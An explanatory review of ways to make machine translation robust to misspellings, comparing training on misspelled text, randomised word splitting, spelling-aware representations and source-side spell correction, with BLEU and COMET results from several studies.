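A developer can train a translation system on misspelled text or change how it represents words. Users can't change the system, but they can correct a text before translating it. Each remedy works under some conditions, and several lower the quality of translations from correctly spelled text.

### Training on misspelled text

The most direct remedy is to add spelling errors to the source side of the training text and leave the translations unchanged. The system then learns to translate "nosie" the same way as "noise".

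Belinkov and Bisk tried this with the letter-based charCNN. For each kind of error, they made one misspelled copy of the training text and trained a new system on it in place of the clean text. For mixtures, they chose a kind of error at random for each sentence. These are the BLEU scores for German:

| Errors in the training text | Clean | Swap | Neighbouring key | Full shuffle | Natural errors |
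|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| Swap | 32.66 | 34.76 | 4.78 | 2.19 | 13.37 |
| Neighbouring key | 32.87 | 10.13 | 33.28 | 1.16 | 13.88 |
| Full shuffle | 33.65 | 33.44 | 3.00 | 33.56 | 14.47 |
| Full shuffle, neighbouring key | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.23 | 31.58 | 15.59 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 4.80 | 0.93 | 34.59 |
| Full shuffle, neighbouring key, natural | 31.29 | 30.93 | 29.81 | 30.04 | 31.60 |

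Each system learned to handle the kinds of errors in its training text, but few others. Training on words with fully shuffled letters also taught the system to handle swapped letters, since a swap is a mild shuffle, but made it worse at handling keyboard slips.

Training on artificial errors hardly helped with real ones. The best mixture of artificial errors raised the score on natural errors from 14.02 to 15.59. Adding natural errors to that mixture raised it to 31.60 but lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points. In French, the same three-way mixture raised the score on natural errors from 17.42 to 31.77 and lowered the score on clean text by 5.6 points. In Czech, it raised the score on natural errors from 10.20 to 18.38 and lowered the score on clean text by 4.7 points.

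The system trained on all three kinds of error partly translated the scrambled Cambridge joke. It translated the opening correctly and continued with "it doesn't matter which technology in a word is going to get the letters".

### Learning a list of misspellings

The high scores on natural errors are probably misleading, because the misspellings in the training and test texts came from the same lookup table, which lists only two or three per word on average. If "nichts" ("nothing") appears thousands of times in the training text, "nichst" will appear often enough for the system to learn it as another German word.

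Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge this overlap. They counted the words in each test text that were missing from the training text, and found about the same share for natural errors as for clean text. This suggests that the misspellings in the test were not new to the system, although Belinkov and Bisk offer it as reassurance. New misspellings would have raised the share of missing words, as every kind of artificial error did.

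The system trained only on natural errors did much better on misspelled German than on correct German. The program replaced every word that had an entry in the table, which removed the correct spelling of 37 percent of the words in the training text. Words such as "nichts" therefore never appeared in their correct spelling during training, so correct text was unfamiliar to the system.

Karpukhin and colleagues divided a list of natural misspellings into two parts, trained a system on one part and tested it on the other. It did about as well as a system trained on text with no misspellings. They don't give the scores, and they suggest that the misspellings may have been too uniform for the system to learn anything general from them. Even so, this is the best available evidence that Belinkov and Bisk's system had mostly memorised particular misspellings.

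### Why artificial errors helped in a later experiment

Karpukhin and colleagues also trained a system on artificial errors alone, and it became much better at translating real ones. The table shows how many BLEU points the training added or removed on the test texts described earlier, in which the share of misspelled words ranged from about 2 percent ("few") to between 25 and 54 percent ("most"):

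| Source language | Clean | Few errors | More errors | Most errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −0.67 | +0.22 | +3.39 | +10.85 |
| French | +0.33 | +1.15 | +3.59 | +7.95 |
| Czech | −0.39 | −0.12 | +0.60 | +2.27 |

On the German text with the most errors, the training recovered half of the points lost to misspellings. It recovered 28 percent in French and 21 percent in Czech.

The two experiments used much the same test and seem to contradict each other, but the training texts differed in three ways.

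The first difference is the kind of error. Belinkov and Bisk's programs rearranged letters or replaced them with neighbouring keys. Karpukhin and colleagues also deleted and inserted letters, and those errors turned out to matter most. On the German text with the most errors, where a system trained on clean text scored 12.49, they tried each kind alone and then left each one out:

| Kind of error | Only this kind | All kinds except this one |
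|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Replacement | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

With all four kinds, the score was 23.34. Leaving out swaps barely changed it, and a single swap accounts for only 6.0 percent of natural errors in German, 2.6 percent in French and 0.4 percent in Czech. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between the remaining letters. A system that has seen many such words can't rely on finding each letter in its usual place.

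The amount of error also differed. Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of full shuffles and keyboard slips altered nearly every word, so the system hardly ever saw correct German in training. Karpukhin and colleagues left 60 percent of the words alone and applied each of their four kinds of error to 10 percent. This probably explains why their systems lost so little translation quality on clean text.

Finally, Belinkov and Bisk trained their system on the same misspelled copy of the text in every pass. Karpukhin and colleagues generated new errors each time, which gave their system little opportunity to memorise particular misspellings.

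Only the kind of error has been tested separately, and that test was imperfect. A system trained on one kind of error saw a quarter as many errors as a system trained on all four. The network was also different, a transformer instead of an older design. But leaving deletions out of the training data lowered the score by 8.4 points, while leaving out swaps lowered it by only 0.3. Both changes removed the same number of errors, so the kind of error clearly matters.

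Czech benefited least, even though 42 percent of its natural errors are single-letter replacements, a type the program also produced. Learners made those errors by confusing letters that sound alike, while the program chose replacements at random. Karpukhin and colleagues think that imitating such errors may require a program with more information about them.

Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how many errors the system will meet. The German system lost 0.67 points on clean text and gained 0.22 when 2.4 percent of the words had errors. If the effect changes evenly between those two rates, it is zero at

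$$2.44 \cdot \frac{0.67}{0.67 + 0.22} \approx 1.8$$

percent of words. The same calculation gives about 2.3 percent for Czech, while the French system gained even on clean text. Differences of a few tenths of a BLEU point may be chance, so these figures are rough. They suggest that on text with as many misspellings as Reddit comments, the training about pays for itself, and that it is a clear gain only for text with many more.

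### Missing accents in Latvian

The errors worth training on also depend on the language. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Bergmanis, Stafanovičs and Pinnis (2020) studied translation into English from Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian. People who type these languages informally often leave out the marks on letters, so that "Balta jūra, zaļa zeme" ("White sea, green land") becomes "Balta jura, zala zeme". Others spell out the sound and write "juura" and "zalja".

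Swapping two adjacent letters in a word can change the meaning of a translation. In a Latvian sentence about Twitter users, the word for "users" is "lietotāji". Misspelled as "leitotāji", it was translated into English as "lieutenants". With the misspelling "liettoāji", the translation referred to "the Twitter countryside" instead of Twitter users.

Bergmanis and colleagues kept all of the clean training text and added a second copy with errors, which doubled the Latvian collection from 45 million sentence pairs to 90 million. The BLEU scores for Latvian were:

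| Latvian test text | Trained on clean text | Trained on clean and misspelled text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19.0 | 19.4 |
| Letters swapped | 17.6 | 19.0 |
| Letters confused with others | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Marks left out | 10.8 | 18.8 |
| Marks spelled out by sound | 8.2 | 18.9 |

Missing marks did several times as much damage as ordinary typos, presumably because they affect many words in a sentence. The training undid nearly all of that damage without worsening translation of clean text in any of the three languages. This fits the explanation above for Belinkov and Bisk's losses, since this system was also trained on the correct form of every sentence.

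Translations also became more consistent. Bergmanis and colleagues made ten misspelled versions of each sentence and counted how many words had to change to turn each version's translation into the clean sentence's translation. For swapped letters in Latvian, the count fell from 17 to 9 per 100 words.

The same programs made the errors for training and for testing, so these scores show how a system performs when its developer has correctly guessed which errors people will make. Developers can predict missing marks more reliably than typing slips, and the test included no real typing slips.

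In a preliminary test with a tenth as much text, the system handled deleted letters slightly better after training on swapped letters (21.3) than after training on deletions (21.1). Training on deletions may therefore matter less for a system that reads pieces of words than it did for Karpukhin and colleagues' system, which read letters, but the gap is too small to support a firmer conclusion.

### Splitting words at random

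A system can also become more tolerant without training on misspellings. The usual tokenizer always splits a word the same way, so the network rarely learns what the smaller pieces of a common word mean, and a typo can leave it with only those pieces.

*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) makes word splitting random during training. At every step in splitting a word, the tokenizer ignores each available merge with a fixed probability, usually 10 percent, and applies the highest-ranked merge that remains. It stops when none remain. After training, the tokenizer works normally.

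With the toy list of merges used earlier (n+o, i+s, no+is, nois+e), the word "noise" would reach the network in these forms:

| Tokens | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| noise | 72.2% |
| no·i·s·e | 9.0% |
| no·is·e | 8.9% |
| nois·e | 8.0% |
| n·o·i·s·e | 1.0% |
| n·o·is·e | 0.9% |

With this list of word pieces, the misspelling "nosie" always becomes no·s·i·e. In the usual kind of training, those pieces never stand for "noise". Random splitting during training turns "noise" into no·i·s·e, the same four pieces in a slightly different order, about one time in eleven.

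To test the effect, Provilkov and colleagues gave every word in the source text a 10 percent chance of losing a letter, gaining one or having one replaced. The BLEU scores were:

| Direction and training pairs | Usual splitting, clean | Usual splitting, misspelled | Random splitting, clean | Random splitting, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 4.5 million | 27.41 | 24.45 | 28.01 | 26.03 |
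| German to English, 4.5 million | 32.69 | 29.71 | 34.19 | 32.03 |
| English to French, 4 million | 33.38 | 30.30 | 33.85 | 32.13 |
| English to French, 16 million | 34.37 | 31.23 | 34.82 | 32.94 |

Random splitting reduced the loss from misspellings by 28 to 44 percent and also improved the translation of clean text. Most other remedies lower the quality of clean-text translation or, at best, leave it unchanged. The gain on clean text shrinks as the training set grows, but the gain on misspelled text was still 1.7 points with 16 million sentence pairs.

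Randomly ignoring merges during training made translation take at most 3 percent longer. Training itself can take longer too. The French system with 4 million sentence pairs needed 600,000 training steps instead of 100,000, although the one with 16 million, where only the source text was split at random, needed no more than usual. If too many merges are ignored, the network learns from pieces close to single letters and can't handle the normal tokens it gets after training.

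The test used random letter changes, so it doesn't show how well the method works for "gekrigt" or a missing umlaut. In principle, the method should help with any error that breaks a word into unusual pieces, but it can't help with a typo that forms another real word.

### Errors in the examples of a prompt

People who translate with a language model can't retrain it, but they can put a few example translations into the prompt. Misspelled examples might help the model tolerate misspellings in the text it translates. *An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation* (2024) found that damaging the examples sometimes improved translation, but this is only weak evidence for the idea because the improvement wasn't consistent.

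The MULTYPO experiments also suggest that examples do little, since typos lowered quality there despite the three misspelled examples in every prompt.

### Representing a word so that a typo changes little

Instead of teaching a network about errors, a developer can try to feed it something that errors barely affect. Belinkov and Bisk tried perhaps the simplest version, which they call meanChar. Each letter $c$ has a vector $e(c)$, and a word of $n$ letters gets the average of them:

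$$v(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e(c_i)$$

A system that represents each word as the average of its character embeddings ignores letter order, so it treats "noise", "nosie" and "iones" as the same word. Trained on clean text, it scored 34.26 BLEU on French and 27.53 on German whether or not the letters were scrambled, while charCNN fell to 1.71 and 1.02 when words were fully shuffled.

Because meanChar ignores letter order, it can tell "no" from "on" or "form" from "from" only by context. On clean text, it scored about eight points below charCNN in French and seven in German. In Czech, it reached only 3.73, possibly because Czech has so many word endings. It was no better than charCNN on other errors, scoring 3.34 on keyboard slips in German and 9.41 on natural errors. Few real misspellings are pure rearrangements, so meanChar's tolerance of scrambled letters is rarely useful.

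Reading single characters or bytes is less drastic, because the letters stay in order and a typo changes only a small part of the input. Peters and Martins report mixed evidence that this makes systems more robust. That is consistent with the failures of charCNN and char2char and with the middling result for typos in the tokenizer experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues.

The slowdown is more certain. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) gives the example of a 200-token English text that becomes 1,000 bytes. A standard transformer compares every position with every other, so five times the length means 25 times as many comparisons. Some newer designs avoid much of the slowdown by grouping the bytes before the main part of the network processes them.

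Peters and Martins also mention systems that translate from pictures of text, an approach Salesky, Etter and Post introduced in 2021. In a picture, "naturlich" differs from "natürlich" only by two missing dots, but a tokenizer may give the two words no tokens in common. Replacing a letter changes the picture more than removing the dots does, so the advantage of these systems should vary with the kind of error.

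### Spelling-aware tokens in 2026

Shravan's proposal keeps the ordinary tokenizer, so the input stays short, but it builds each token's vector from its spelling. The spelling can be pictured as a grid with a row for every possible byte and a column for every position in the token. For the token "noise", the grid has a mark in row n of column 1, row o of column 2, and so on. A fixed calculation adjusts for length, and a trained layer turns the grid into the vector the network uses. Tokens with similar spellings therefore start out with similar vectors.

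Shravan trained two small language models of 124 million parameters that differed only in their vectors, then gave them 110 pairs of prompts, each with a clean version and one containing a typo. The most likely next token stayed the same for 61 pairs (55.5 percent) with the new vectors and 52 pairs (47.3 percent) with the usual ones. This difference could be chance, and none of the prompts involved translation.

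The design also has limits for translation. In the toy example, "noide" still breaks into no·i·d·e, and the lone "i" sits in column 1 of its own grid, so it shares nothing with the "i" in column 3 of "noise". Words such as "nation" and "notion" start out with similar representations, which the rest of the network has to separate. Shravan reports that the new model tended to repeat a misspelling such as "netwrok" in its own text, while the usual model lost track of it. In a translation, that might produce more copied misspellings.

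Rathore, Gole and colleagues (2026), in *SuTRA*, changed the tokenizer itself for Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. Ordinary merging goes by frequency alone and can cut across the root of a word. SuTRA gives a pair a lower score the more often merging it would cross a boundary between a root and an ending. If a pair occurs $f$ times and crosses a boundary in $\chi$ of them, its score is

$$S = f \cdot \left(1 - \frac{\chi}{f}\right)^{\gamma}$$

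When $\gamma$ is 2, a pair that occurs 1,000 times and crosses a boundary in 500 of them scores 250, so it ranks below a pair that occurs 300 times and never crosses one. The value of $\gamma$ falls as the tokenizer builds its vocabulary, which reduces the penalty for later merges. SuTRA also never separates a vowel sign from its consonant.

Rathore and colleagues altered 10,000 words in each language by adding typos and changing endings, then measured how often this changed the tokens of a word's root. Byte-pair encoding scored between 0.23 and 0.32, and SuTRA scored close to zero.

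They didn't translate the altered words, however. On ordinary text, SuTRA's translations scored higher than those with byte-pair encoding by 5.3 points from Hindi into Marathi and 2.3 points from Marathi into Hindi, on a scale that compares sequences of characters. (The average gain of 8.08 points in the paper's summary matches a comparison with the mean of all six other tokenizers, several of which did badly.)

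Stable tokens don't guarantee good translations. SuperBPE, another tokenizer in the comparison, kept far more of its tokens after a typo than byte-pair encoding did, but it produced the worst translations in both directions. SuTRA plausibly helps with typos, but no one has tested it on misspelled sentences.

### Correcting the text first

Source correction leaves the translation system alone and repairs its input. It works with any system, including one whose developer publishes nothing about it.

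Belinkov and Bisk ran their texts with natural errors through Google's spell-checker, accepted its first suggestion for every mistake it found, and gave the result to Google Translate:

| Source language | Clean | Natural errors | Natural errors after spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spell-checking recovered about a third of the lost points in German and less than a fifth in French, but it increased the loss in Czech. The checker often had a single suggestion for a French or German mistake, but for a Czech one it tended to list many forms of the same word, and the first was often wrong. Choosing the right ending requires understanding the sentence's grammar.

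Peters and Martins tested two newer spelling correctors on English. JamSpell is a small program that uses the neighbouring words and processes over 10,000 words a second on a laptop. The other is a version of mT5, a neural network with 1.2 billion parameters, that they trained to correct spelling. It uses the whole sentence, but it is much slower and sometimes produces text with no basis in the input.

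When every word had an error, they measured how close each corrector brought the text to the original, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match:

| Kind of error | No correction | JamSpell | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 40.0 | 75.5 | 85.8 |
| Dropped letter | 47.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| Doubled letter | 68.2 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| Neighbouring key | 45.7 | 78.0 | 87.9 |

Dropped letters were the hardest to repair, probably because a missing letter leaves no trace of what it was.

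How much spelling correction helped depended on the translation system. When at least half of the words had errors, correcting the text with mT5 raised the English-to-French COMET score of OPUS, an older type of system, by more than 40 points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5's translations got slightly worse. GPT-3.5 could already translate most of the misspelled words correctly, so correction helped it little and introduced new mistakes.

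Both correctors were nearly harmless on clean sentences. The mT5 corrector never lowered the COMET score by more than 0.11 points, and JamSpell never lowered it by as much as half a point, so leaving either switched on seems safe.

Reddit comments showed that it isn't. Peters and Martins corrected the English comments from the MTNT collection before translating them into French, and both correctors lowered the score of every system:

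| System | No correction | JamSpell | mT5 | Best of the three for each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.51 | 76.42 | 76.41 | 78.65 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 78.09 | 77.88 | 80.11 |
| Tower | 80.65 | 79.17 | 79.34 | 81.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 79.68 | 80.16 | 82.16 |

Results for individual sentences varied widely around these averages. With mT5, 29.2 percent of Tower's translations improved and 34.5 percent got worse. JamSpell made changes less often but had worse results, with 9.4 percent of translations improving and 23.8 percent getting worse.

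The last column of the table shows the gain from choosing perfectly, for each sentence, whether to use a correction. Users can't do this in practice because it requires a reference translation. The column also slightly overstates the benefit of correction, because the best of three scores is usually above average even when the differences are due to chance. Still, a program that correctly detected when to leave a sentence alone might turn correction from a loss into a gain of up to a point.

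### How a correction becomes a mistranslation

When a corrector changes a word wrongly, the translation system receives the mistake without the writer's original spelling. Researchers call this error propagation. For example, in "Im lateraly cryign", from the post that Gemma translated earlier, a spell-checker could easily change "lateraly" to "laterally", the nearest dictionary word, although the writer meant "literally". A translation system might have translated the misspelling correctly from context, but given "laterally", it would probably translate the word as "sideways".

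Text with few misspellings gives a corrector many opportunities to do harm and few to help. Let $m$ be the share of words that are misspelled, $r$ the share of those that the corrector repairs, and $f$ the share of correct words that it wrongly changes. Correction reduces the number of wrong words only if

$$m \cdot r > (1 - m) \cdot f$$

Suppose a corrector repairs 80 percent of misspellings. If half of all words are misspelled, it reduces the number of errors as long as it damages fewer than 80 percent of the correct words, which even a poor corrector would manage. If 2.18 percent of words are misspelled, the estimated rate for English Reddit comments, it must damage fewer than 1.8 percent of the correct words.

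The limit is even stricter for a system that copes well with misspellings. If a wrong correction does $k$ times as much harm as an uncorrected misspelling, then $f$ has to be $k$ times smaller. For OPUS, $k$ may be close to 1, because a misspelled word is often lost anyway. For a system like GPT-3.5, $k$ is larger, because a typo does very little harm while a wrong word is still as harmful. If $k$ is 10, the corrector can damage no more than about one correct word in 560.

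A spelling corrector trained on other text can mistake the names, slang and abbreviations in Reddit comments for misspellings. Clean test sentences don't reveal this danger because they are written in the standard English that correctors are trained on. The mT5 corrector changed the quality of Tower's translation for about 64 percent of the sentences, but a misspelling rate of 2.18 percent would put an error in only about 36 percent of 20-word sentences. Unless the comments were unusually long, the corrector must have altered many sentences that contained no misspelling.

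### Choosing a remedy

Developers of small systems have the most to gain and the widest choice of methods. Random splitting is the obvious starting point because it also improves the translation of clean text and needs no list of errors. If users make many mistakes, developers can add misspelled copies of the training sentences while keeping the clean ones. These copies should have deleted and inserted letters, omit the marks that people leave out in that language, and contain new errors on every training pass. Real examples help more for social media, where further training on Reddit comments improved OPUS more than even the perfect choice of corrections did.

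Special training is harder to justify for a large model. Peters and Martins point out that it becomes more expensive as models grow, and that nobody can add a new way of representing words to a finished model. Special training would also prevent only a small loss of quality in the languages the model translates best. A developer would do better to measure the loss in each language first, then add training text, including misspelled text, where the model is weak. Automatic correction makes sense only for very noisy input in a language with a reliable corrector, and even then a strong model may not benefit.

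Users of a closed translation service can change only the text they send. The writer is the safest person to correct that text, because they know whether "lateraly" was supposed to be "literally" and can use a spell-checker to find mistakes without accepting its first suggestion. A company that sends other people's messages to such a service can't ask each writer, so it should compare translations of a sample of those messages with and without spelling correction. It should leave correction off for informal text unless correction improves the translations in the sample.
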